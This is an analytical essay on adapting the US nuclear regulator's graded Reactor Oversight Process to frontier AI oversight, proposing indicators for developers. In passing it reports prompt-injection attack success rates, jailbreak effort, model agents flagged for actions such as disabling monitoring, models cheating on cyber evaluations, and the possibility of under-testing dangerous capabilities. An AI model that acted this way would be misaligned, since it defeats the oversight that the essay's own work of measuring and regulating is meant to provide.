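# Applying the US nuclear regulator's graded oversight to frontier AI

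## How the reactor scheme works, and what frontier AI oversight consists of today

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors, uses the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) to inspect operating power reactors, rate their safety performance and decide how to respond when performance declines. The ROP has been in force since April 2000. Operators report a set of numbers every quarter, inspectors look for deficiencies at the plants, and the NRC gives each result one of four colours. A published table, the action matrix, shows the regulatory response to each combination of colours. A plant with good results receives a minimum programme of inspection. A plant with worse results receives more inspection and attention from more senior officials, and a plant with the worst results has to shut down.

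Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no regulator that works this way. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities, along with test results for their major models, and laws in California and the European Union now require part of this. Whether a regulator could base NRC-style graded responses on these policies and results depends on how much of the reactor scheme relies on features specific to reactors.

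### Why the NRC changed its method

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC began grading each plant every one to two years in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. The programme was called Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (a licensee is a company the NRC licenses to run a reactor). By the late 1990s the public, the industry and Congress were complaining that the agency's judgments were subjective and unpredictable and that its regional offices treated similar problems differently, according to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024). Senior NRC managers also kept a "Watch List" of troubled plants, and a place on it usually meant a shutdown of one to two years that could cost $250 million to $500 million.

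Two designs competed to replace the old ratings. In 1998, NRC staff proposed scoring inspection findings, adding up the scores and comparing the totals with thresholds. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, instead wanted objective indicators, with thresholds separating three bands of performance: one in which the utility handles its own problems, one in which the regulator responds, and one that is unacceptable. The final scheme kept the industry's bands and used inspection findings alongside the indicators. The NRC tested it at eight sites for six months in 1999, and the panel that evaluated the trial included both the trade association and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. Dave Lochbaum, who wrote for that group, later judged the new process "less imperfect" than the old one. According to his *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*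 (2014), it looked at narrower areas of performance and did so every three months.

The new process also changed how the NRC responds when a plant's performance declines. Under the old programme, the agency often issued fines long after the violation, and they cost operators much less than the repairs. The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes a system that replaces most fines with specified actions and reserves fines mainly for conduct such as wilful misreporting or discrimination against workers who raise safety concerns. The agency's stated goals were to maintain safety, raise public confidence through predictability and consistency, focus on the issues that matter most for safety, and cut unnecessary burden.

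### From a shutdown to a regulatory response

The NRC divides reactor oversight into three strategic areas (reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards) and subdivides these into seven "cornerstones". Each cornerstone has its own inspections and performance indicators.

| Strategic area | Cornerstone | Aim | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Few events that upset the plant | Unplanned shutdowns |
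| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Safety systems that work when needed | Emergency power supply |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Intact fuel cladding, coolant system and containment | Coolant leakage |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Staff able to carry out the emergency plan | Performance in drills |
| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | No harmful releases in routine operation | Reportable releases |
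| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Low doses to workers | Control of exposure |
| Safeguards | Security | Protection against sabotage and theft | Not public |

The first four cornerstones follow the course of an accident. Something upsets the plant, the systems meant to handle it fail, the physical barriers around the fuel give way, and the emergency plan is the public's last protection. Three other elements apply to all seven cornerstones: human performance, the operator's ability to find and fix its own problems, and a workplace where employees feel free to raise concerns.

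If a faulty pump causes a reactor to shut down automatically, which engineers call a scram, the event falls under the first cornerstone. The operator adds it to the count of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. If the reactor has had four such shutdowns in a year and ran for 8,000 hours, the indicator is 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.5. The cut-offs in the NRC's *Performance Indicators* are 3.0 for White, 6.0 for Yellow and 25.0 for Red, so this plant is White. With three shutdowns, it would have scored 2.6 and stayed Green.

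Under the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, the operator should submit the figure within 21 days of the end of the quarter, and the regional office normally completes its review a few weeks later. NRC inspectors also compare the reported number of shutdowns with the operator's separate event reports.

The pump fault may also reach the NRC through inspections. If inspectors trace it to a maintenance error that the operator should have prevented, they have a finding, meaning a deficiency that they attribute to the operator. The NRC assigns the finding a colour through its significance determination process. Inspectors first screen out findings that do not significantly raise the plant's risk. These are Green, and the operator corrects any violation involved through its own programme, without formal enforcement. The rest go to a fuller risk assessment,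 in which the NRC's risk specialists may take part and the plant's staff may give their views.

Indicators and findings share the four colours, but the NRC defines them differently for each.

| Colour | Performance indicator | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance within the expected range | Very low significance |
| White | Outside the expected range, but the cornerstone's objectives still met | Low to moderate significance |
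| Yellow | Objectives met, with a minimal reduction in safety margin | Substantial significance |
| Red | Significant reduction in safety margin | High significance |

A plant can have some faults and still be Green. *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC's public brochure, acknowledges that equipment problems and human errors will occur in any industrial plant, and the indicators allow for them within wide safety margins. The Yellow row is harder to defend, because "minimal" and "substantial" are not obviously the same degree of trouble. Yet one of the founding principles in the NRC basis document is that crossing an indicator threshold and crossing an inspection threshold have the same meaning for safety and lead to the same level of regulatory involvement. The designers had to decree that equivalence, and an AI regulator that wanted to put test scores and inspection findings on one scale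 would have to do the same with less evidence.

A single White input moves the plant from the first of the matrix's five columns to the second. The NRC then carries out a supplemental inspection, beyond the routine programme, to check that the operator has dealt with the cause. For 2025 the NRC (2026) placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the first column and the other five in the second.

The scheme is changing. In January 2026 the commissioners decided, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), that several White inputs together would no longer put a plant in the third column. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added revised entry criteria to the manual in May. In March the commissioners also approved cutting routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, though the NRC (2026) is keeping at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant.

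### Probabilistic risk assessment and core damage frequency

The colours are based on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method the nuclear industry has used for decades to model how accidents could happen at a plant and how often. Analysts begin with events that can upset the plant, such as the loss of outside electricity, and estimate how frequently each happens. For each event, they list the equipment and human actions that should bring the reactor to a safe state, estimate the chance that each will fail, and trace the possible combinations of success and failure to their outcomes. Some combinations end in damage to the fuel in the reactor's core, and their total expected frequency, per reactor per year, is the core damage frequency. Core damage does not necessarily lead to a public disaster, because the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in.

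In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in twenty years (0.05 per year), its emergency generators all fail on one such occasion in a thousand, and the staff cannot restore power in time in one in ten of those cases. This path contributes 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year to the core damage frequency, or one accident in 200,000 years of operation. If one generator is out of order for a whole year, the chance of losing all emergency power rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The contribution becomes 0.00005 per year, and the increase of 0.000045 measures how much the broken generator matters. For five groups of safety systems, including emergency power, the NRC sets the White line at an increase of one in a million per year, the Yellow line at one in 100,000 and the Red line at one in 10,000, so the increase in this example would be Yellow.

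The calculation lets analysts compare unlike equipment faults. They can express both a broken generator and a leaking valve as an added yearly chance of core damage and say which is worse. The NRC also uses risk assessments to decide where inspectors should spend their time, as its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) explains.

Some indicators, however, are not based on core damage frequency. The indicator for emergency drills turns White when performance falls below 90% and Yellow below 70%, and the indicators for radiation exposures and releases use counts. None of these indicators has a Red threshold. So the NRC already runs part of its scheme on percentages, counts and expert judgment. This matters for AI because nobody has an equivalent of core damage frequency for it.

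### Frontier developers and those who oversee them

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are the usual examples of frontier developers. Because "most capable" is too imprecise for a law, legislators have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law applies from 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's safety requirements for the most capable models apply from 10²⁵, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR.

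A developer's safety framework is its standing policy on catastrophic risk. The developer typically names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, explains how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards for models that have them. The framework also covers the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the role of outside experts. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

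A system card is a report on a particular model, which the developer usually publishes when it releases that model. It contains results from tests of dangerous capabilities, a description of the safeguards, and any troublesome behaviour that testers observed. The developer often adds its own judgment of where the model stands under the framework. The card is the closest thing developers now publish to a reactor operator's quarterly return, but the two are only loosely alike. Cards follow model releases, so a developer may publish two in one quarter or none for many months. Developers also choose many of their own tests and how to run them, so the figures on two cards may not be comparable, whereas all reactor operators count unplanned shutdowns by the same definition.

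Several bodies oversee these companies. In Europe, the responsible body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, whose enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with the developers. Some of this, particularly the quarterly summaries, already resembles the reactor scheme. But none of the rules that Kodama and Chen summarise ties a given measurement to a given regulatory response, and that link is what makes the rest of the ROP effective.

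### Which parts depend on reactors

Some parts of the scheme clearly depend on features of reactors. The numerical scale for rating findings needs a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which requires a machine whose ways of failing engineers understand. The cornerstones for reactor safety require an accident that unfolds in known stages. A threshold for "expected performance" needs enough similar plants, running for long enough, to establish what is normal. Regular reporting in a fixed format, inspectors who check the reports, and a published table of responses have no obvious tie to nuclear physics. It is less clear whether these would still be worth having without the reactor-dependent parts, since the usefulness of a table of responses depends on the quality of the ratings that go into it.

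Supporters of such a scheme can claim two main gains: predictability and less room for arbitrary discretion. A company that knows in advance how the regulator will respond to a bad result can plan to avoid one, and the public can see whether the regulator did what it had announced. Discretion was a problem in the Watch List years, when the NRC's regional administrators could override the senior managers' collective decision, and the results did not always fit the data on the plant. AI regulation would be exposed to the same problem, perhaps more so, because it would cover a handful of very rich companies that each attract a great deal of political interest.

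Four concerns weigh against these gains. The most basic is that frontier AI has no mature risk model. The NRC could draw on four decades of operating experience when it built the ROP. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and no agreed way to calculate how much a weak safeguard raises the chance of one.

Frontier AI also changes faster than reactors do. According to the NRC paper, staff reviewed the seven cornerstones in 2026 by comparing them with the designs of the reactors now running, and found them still valid after 25 years. Frontier developers replace their leading models within months, and a test that separates safe from dangerous models this year may no longer work next year.

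Reporting incentives are a problem even in reactor oversight. If finding problems brings more inspection, a company that searches hard for its own faults may fare worse than one that does not look. The NRC's commissioners recognized this in 1999, when they told staff to consider how to treat problems that operators find themselves, so as not to discourage the search. The NRC was still adjusting its approach in January 2026, when it decided to leave White findings that operators identify themselves out of the action matrix while still requiring a follow-up inspection.

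Gaming, the last of the four, improves a number while the risk stays the same or gets worse, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. A reactor operator close to the White line has a reason to hesitate before shutting down manually, even when a prompt shutdown may be safer. An AI developer could train a model on problems that resemble a regulator's test, or test for dangerous capabilities with too little effort to reveal them.

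## What twenty-five years of reactor results show about the scheme

These four concerns would matter less if the ROP had clearly worked for reactors. American reactors have become safer by most of the NRC's measures in the more than 25 years the scheme has been running. It is far less clear how much of this improvement the scheme caused, or how well it identifies plants that are getting worse.

### Testing the first indicators

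Before the launch, the industry and the NRC each checked the proposed indicators against plants whose quality they thought they already knew. The Nuclear Energy Institute used eight plants it had sorted into excellent, average and declining performers, plus eight from the NRC's Watch List, and concluded that the indicators distinguished the levels of performance. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes a later test by NRC staff on 17 reactors, each of which the agency's senior managers had already placed in one of four groups.

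| Managers' earlier rating | Reactors in the test |
|---|---|
| Superior | Callaway; Vogtle 1 and 2 |
| Average | Davis-Besse; Point Beach 1 and 2; Three Mile Island 1 |
| Declining | Cooper; D.C. Cook 1 and 2; Hope Creek |
| Watch List | Crystal River; Indian Point 3; Maine Yankee; Millstone 1, 2 and 3 |

The staff wanted to know whether the indicators separated these groups, whether they worsened gradually instead of jumping from Green to Red, and whether they worsened before the managers stepped in. The indicators generally separated the superior plants from the poor ones but did less well with average plants. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' ratings best. Some plants were rated poor because of design faults or other problems that had no valid indicator, and the staff expected inspectors to keep finding those problems.

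A separate test of the indicator for radioactive releases gave a similar result. None of the six good performers reached White, but only four of the eleven poor performers did.

The 17-reactor test was small, with only three superior reactors at two sites. It also used an odd benchmark, the same managers' judgments that the industry had attacked as subjective. Agreement with those judgments shows that the indicators could reproduce an experienced opinion of a plant, but not that they could predict accidents. The indicators' weakness on mid-range plants is probably the more serious limitation, because a regulator seldom needs an indicator to find its worst plant.

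### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse in Ohio, one of the four average reactors in the test, had been under the ROP for almost two years when workers found a cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel in early 2002. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant.

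None of the NRC's indicators measures corrosion. The closest one measures coolant leakage, and the NRC took its thresholds from each plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence. A leak well below those limits leaves the indicator Green even while the acid is dissolving the vessel. Finding the damage required somebody to look at the lid. The NRC inspectors stationed at the plant did not stop the corrosion either.

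The NRC accepts that a few significant events will occur with little or no earlier sign of declining performance, and says that its indicators do not cover every aspect of a plant. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* cites Davis-Besse among several early events that showed how individual operators can fail even in a mature industry. A scheme based on industry-wide averages could easily miss such failures.

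### Better results, uncertain causes

In the February 2026 paper that proposed cutting inspections, NRC staff compared the scheme's early years with recent ones. The first row below covers accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that moved a reactor measurably closer to core damage.

| Measure, per year | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors | 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% |
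| Reactor shutdowns (scrams) | First five years of the ROP and the years since 2020 | Roughly halved |
| Findings rated White or worse | 2000–2014 and the years since 2015 | Down about 70% |
| Indicators at White or worse | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | Down 86% |

Shutdowns rose slightly towards the end of the period, but the overall trend is hard to dispute. The precursor count is probably the best evidence of this, because the NRC kept its criteria fairly constant throughout.

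Factors other than the scheme may have contributed to the fall in White-or-worse findings. The staff attributed much of it to changes in the plants that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. Some of it came from the NRC's re-evaluation of its thresholds for security findings, after which the same fault could receive a milder colour. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* attributes part of the reduction in risk to the backup equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also assesses plants and sets standards, and operators had plenty of reasons to learn from one another's breakdowns.

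The NRC moved all its operating plants to the new scheme together, so there is no comparison group to show whether the scheme caused the improvement. The data begin in 2000, so they cannot show whether the improvement was already under way. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but the staff found essentially the same trends per operating reactor. That calculation adjusts for the number of reactors but not for which ones closed. If the weaker plants were more likely to close, the average would improve even if no individual plant did.

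Counts of findings also depend on the inspectors who make them. The number of Green findings varied between the NRC's regions, most widely in 2013, and fell after the agency trained inspectors to apply the rules more uniformly. It was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again. The staff sensibly gave these findings less weight than the measures in the table.

*Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025), a paper from the NRC's executive director, reviews how the agency learned of the serious problems behind the 84 findings rated White or worse between 2015 and 2024. About 65% either became apparent on their own, for instance through an equipment failure, or emerged from inspections after an event, follow-up of operators' event reports, or samples taken by resident inspectors. The other 35% came from inspections of security,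 emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Routine engineering inspections, which look for hidden design faults before anything fails, do not appear in either group.

This casts doubt on whether the scheme gives early warning. There is also little recent evidence on whether its stronger responses improve a struggling plant's performance, since Gavrilas reports that only two plants had entered the third column of the action matrix since 2016.

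### The review that began with indicators

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress directed the NRC to look for efficiencies in its oversight, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff's first response was to improve the indicators. Gavrilas proposed reviewing all of them, for the first time since 2006. Plants now collect far more data than they did in 2000, so new indicators could cover more of each cornerstone, and the NRC could trim inspections that the new indicators made redundant.

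The staff gave up this plan shortly after starting it. Industry representatives told them that the NRC already had access to enough plant data to decide where to inspect, and the staff concluded that a wholesale redesign would not bring the expected benefits. They turned to the inspections instead. They had planned to use better indicators to justify fewer inspections, but relied on the industry's past performance under the old indicators. Crowell called the abandoned review a missed opportunity, partly because it could have produced an approach suited to both new and old reactor designs.

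The 38% cut in routine inspection hours comes only partly from the revised version of the staff's proposals that the commissioners approved on 25 March 2026. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the cut also includes savings from 2025 and changes to security inspections that were still proposals at the time. The staff estimate that the total will fall from 2,018 hours a year at a typical site to 1,245. Emergency preparedness has the largest percentage cut, from 144 hours to 63.

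Some of the commissioners' changes raised the estimate and others lowered it. The staff had wanted to fold a team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems into the resident inspectors' work. The commissioners kept the team inspection but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They also decided to hold the main engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. NRC slides list the effect of that decision as about 58 hours a year, compared with 175 in the staff's proposal.

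### Is less inspection justified?

The case for the cut is that performance improved a great deal while the inspection programme, by the staff's figures, shrank by only about 7% from its original 2,165 hours. Several procedures took many hours and produced few significant findings. Inspectors told the staff that some of this work was not worth the time, and Weaver concluded that the agency could reduce it without compromising safety.

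Crowell disputes the claim that inspection hours stayed roughly level, pointing out that they peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. The large fall in serious findings therefore followed the years of heaviest inspection. This does not prove that the inspections caused the fall, but it weakens the claim that performance and inspection were largely unrelated.

The deeper disagreement is over what a lack of findings means. It may mean that an inspection is a waste of time, or that operators maintain an area well because they know it will be inspected. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argues that engineering inspections mostly produce minor findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing rather than equipment that has already failed. On that view, the absence of engineering inspections from the list of serious findings is not evidence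 against their value. We cannot tell from the NRC's trend data which reading is right, but results from the coming years of reduced inspection may help settle the question.

A less publicised change could matter as much as the hours. Inspectors will now generally record a Green finding only if a problem had an actual effect, such as making a safety system unavailable. A fault that reduces a safety margin without casting doubt on whether the equipment would work counts as minor. The operator still has to correct it, but the NRC no longer documents it as a finding in its public reports. The staff expect this to make ratings more consistent, which is reasonable because inspectors had disagreed for years over what was worth recording. But slow deterioration often begins with a loss of margin, and the public reports will now contain less evidence of it.

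NRC staff acknowledged most of these dangers. They warned that inspectors might miss hidden faults and notice early signs of decline later than before. Marzano feared that the combined changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. One of the smaller cuts the staff recommended was to the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse. They cited inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance.

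### Since the vote

The NRC set 1 July 2026 as the start date for the new inspection procedures. It now reviews indicators one at a time, and the industry's first proposals were to remove some. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, records that the Nuclear Energy Institute submitted papers in April recommending that the NRC drop two indicators. One counts shutdowns with complications, which make extra demands on the operating staff. The other tracks the reliability and availability of important safety systems, including emergency power.

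Both indicators would be a real loss. When the NRC tested the first against past events with complete enough records, the indicator identified every accident precursor and every special inspection that involved a shutdown. The second is one of the few whose thresholds come directly from core damage frequency. The NRC's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 23 July still listed the status of the two papers for discussion.

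The NRC plans to finish its main assessment of the changes in December 2028. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that the staff will decide most future revisions and inform the commissioners instead of asking for their approval, sometimes in notes that the public never sees. This makes the scheme easier to correct if performance declines, but also easier to cut further.

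### Indicators never worked alone

*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) dates the NRC's practice of keeping resident inspectors at every plant to the aftermath of Three Mile Island, some two decades before the ROP and its indicators. When NRC staff looked for hours to cut in 2025, they assumed the residents would stay. The staff now rely on residents more heavily, because residents will take over some of the work of visiting specialists.

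Such a presence is hard to sustain. The NRC's review of its own work for 2025, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026), reports a Red rating for the completion of routine inspections, which Aird attributes to that year's government shutdown. Seven resident offices were also less than 90% staffed.

The NRC has never relied on reported figures alone to oversee reactors. Inspectors looked for design faults that the first indicators could not detect, checked the figures operators submitted, and contributed to many of the serious findings of the past decade. The improvement in reactor safety since 2000 is therefore not evidence that an AI regulator could succeed by collecting quarterly figures from developers without placing inspectors inside the companies.

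## Indicators that AI developers could report

Inspectors stationed at an AI company would still need figures to show them where to look, and the public would need figures to follow how the company was doing. Choosing them is hard. In 1999 an NRC task group picked the first reactor indicators by looking for measures that met six criteria, which the NRC still lists in its manual. A good indicator:

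1. is something people can measure objectively;
2. allows the regulator to set a threshold that reflects risk;
3. gives a reasonable sample of performance in its area;
4. is a valid sign of that performance, which others can verify;
5. encourages the company and the regulator to act in the right way;
6. leaves enough time to correct a problem before it endangers the public.

Few reactor indicators meet all six. The NRC regards unplanned changes in a reactor's power as a leading indicator, meaning one that moves before more serious trouble occurs. But the agency could not tie these changes to risk data, so the indicator has a White threshold but no higher ones. The count of unplanned shutdowns is closer to a lagging indicator, because a shutdown is one of the events the NRC wants to prevent, but this indicator's upper thresholds do come from risk models. A regulator that wants early warning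 will often have to accept an indicator with a weaker link to risk.

Indicators can also create bad incentives. Plants report how often their staff make accurate and timely decisions in emergency drills. NRC staff saw that a plant could keep this figure high by sending the same few well-coached people to every drill, so they added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who take part. A plant stays Green on this indicator if the share is at least 80%. Some NRC staff also worried that a plant with falling results would schedule extra drills to raise its average. The agency decided to allow this because extra practice improves emergency response. Any AI indicator can be tested in the same way, by asking whether the easiest way for a developer to improve the figure would make anyone safer.

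### From a tolerable risk to a pair of thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power for AI developers. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the number of user requests each month that get past a model's restrictions. The developer pairs each risk indicator's threshold with one that the control indicator must meet if the risk threshold is reached.

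The two indicators are based on a risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm that society will accept. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. If a model in that example scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity problems, its developer must meet security level 3 on a scale of how hard the model's weights are to steal.

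Invented numbers can illustrate the steps in between. Suppose the damage can happen only if criminals steal the model and attack with it. The yearly risk is the chance of theft multiplied by the chance that the thieves then cause $500 million of damage. Experts judge that thieves with a model that scores 60% would succeed 20% of the time. To keep the yearly risk at or below 1%, the chance of theft must be no more than 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5% a year. The developer therefore needs security level 3, the lowest level at which experts put the chance of theft under 5%. If its next model raised the thieves' chance of success to 50%, the limit on the chance of theft would fall to 2%, and level 3 might no longer be enough.

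Any two of the tolerance, the capability and the control determine the third. A developer that cannot reach the required control has to stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues add that frontier developers have few strong safeguards to choose from, so in practice they can mainly vary the model's capability.

The 20% figure is the weak point. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such numbers from structured surveys of experts, who might be asked which task a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. They accept that this link is still hard to quantify, so the threshold reflects risk only as well as the experts' guesses do. Even so, a written guess has an advantage over a test score alone, because other people can see and dispute it.

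Developers already use half of this method. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes from tests against well-protected software that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and it sets out the safeguards that this level requires. These safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using the model for certain attacks. That is a reasonable aim, but a regulator could not compare it with a quarterly figure and would need a numerical control indicator.

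### Why capability scores should not get a colour

Every policy covered by the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) used capability thresholds, but capability scores are a poor fit for the NRC's colour ratings. The NRC's indicators measure how well an operator runs its plant, and a capable model is not a fault in the way that a string of shutdowns is. Capability should determine how good the safeguards must be, which puts it on the "if" side of the pair. The colours should apply to safeguard indicators, which measure how well the protections work, and organisational indicators, which measure how well the company manages them.

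Models also quickly reach the maximum score on capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had models try to break into a hardened simulation of a company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The score went from zero to the maximum between one model and the next, without the gradual change that NRC staff had looked for in reactor indicators.

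The result has many limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, the test produced a graded measure, not only a pass or fail. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Cost per success could keep a test useful for a while after pass or fail no longer distinguishes between models. The regulator would have to fix the budget, because AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes the capability it measures. AISI has also found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

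Reactor indicators go out of date too. The NRC retired one on the reliability of emergency sirens because local authorities were expected to move to a national alert system, which would have left plants with no useful data to report. An AI regulator would have to replace indicators far more often.

### Five oversight areas

AI has no agreed accident sequence like the one behind the reactor cornerstones, so a regulator would do better to group indicators by what the developer must control. Most of this falls into five oversight areas: safeguards against misuse, model security, model behaviour, incident handling and internal governance.

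Safeguards against misuse limit what users can get a model to do. Model security protects the weights from theft. Model behaviour covers actions by the model that nobody authorised, especially when it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The last two areas concern the company itself. The NRC considers similar matters across all its cornerstones, but they deserve separate areas in AI because the technical indicators are weaker and a regulator would have to rely more on signs of good management.

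Campos and colleagues also want control indicators for "assurance", meaning positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm. A separate area for this would be premature because, as they acknowledge, by early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance for large language models.

The table below lists eight candidate indicators. A red team is a group of testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, and an agent-hour is one copy of a model working as an agent for one hour.

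| Oversight area | Candidate indicator | Unit and denominator | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Red-team success | % of attack scenarios that succeed within 15 attempts | Safeguard, leading |
| Safeguards against misuse | Jailbreak effort | Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak, per model | Safeguard, leading |
| Model security | Missed thefts | % of simulated thefts that security staff fail to notice within 24 hours | Safeguard, leading |
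| Model security | Access to weights | People able to copy the full weights, per 1,000 staff | Organisational, leading |
| Model behaviour | Unauthorised actions | Serious actions per million agent-hours | Safeguard, lagging |
| Model behaviour | Monitoring coverage | % of agent-hours that the developer monitors | Safeguard, leading |
| Incident handling | Time to close | Median days per serious safety issue | Organisational, lagging |
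| Internal governance | Reviews on time | % of internal and public launches with the required safety review complete beforehand | Organisational, leading |

Scored against the NRC's criteria, they come out as follows. The scores are judgments, and they assume that the regulator writes the definitions.

| Indicator | Measurable | Threshold reflects risk | Reasonable sample | Valid and verifiable | Right incentives | Time to correct |
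|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team success | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Jailbreak effort | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Missed thefts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to weights | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unauthorised actions | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Monitoring coverage | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
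| Time to close | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Reviews on time | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

No candidate indicator gets a "Yes" for its link to risk. This is a serious weakness, though the NRC has accepted a milder version of it in its drill and radiation indicators. Setting thresholds without a risk model is a separate problem for an AI regulator.

### Attacks and simulated thefts

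The success rate of red-team attacks is probably the easiest indicator to start with, because testers already produce the figures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 selected attacks to see whether hostile instructions hidden in outside material could redirect an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated attack success rate, over 15 attempts per scenario, of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

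An attack's measured success rate depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 0.6% chance of working on each independent try has about a 9% chance of working at least once in fifteen. Reporting only single attempts could therefore make the same model look more than ten times safer. Results also depend on the choice of attacks, since a developer can train a model to resist the ones it expects. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. A regulator could go further and keep its own attacks secret.

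Success rates, like capability scores, can get too close to their maximum to show further improvement. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models do almost perfectly on them. The effort needed to jailbreak a model leaves more room to measure improvement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. However, this figure depends on the testers' skill and may rest on a single discovery per model.

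The missed-thefts indicator scores best of the eight, largely because it resembles the NRC's emergency drills. A company can repeat the exercise as often as it likes, and if it runs extra exercises to improve its average, it will probably get better at catching thieves. The regulator would need to vary the exercises, or the security staff would learn to recognise them. It might also have to keep the results confidential to avoid helping an adversary, as the NRC does with its security indicator.

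### Counting unauthorised actions

OpenAI's system card includes something close to a count of unauthorised actions. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the final step with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (627 per million tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (1,346 per million).

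Even with a sample of this size, 34 flags would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 430 to 880 per million. A smaller developer with a few thousand tasks might, by chance, record no flags in one quarter and three in the next without any change in its model. The NRC had the same problem with emergency drills. It had planned three indicators but found that a typical plant would produce only about 60 results a year, so it combined the three into one.

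Agent-hours are also an awkward denominator because they aren't comparable across models. The NRC counts shutdowns per 7,000 hours because a reactor running at 80% of capacity operates for about that long in a year, and an hour of operation is much the same at every plant. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each took one unauthorised action during a typical run on AISI's simulated network, the newer model's hourly rate would be 2.8 times as high, only because it finishes sooner. Tasks vary too much in length to replace hours altogether, so developers should report incidents per task as well as per agent-hour.

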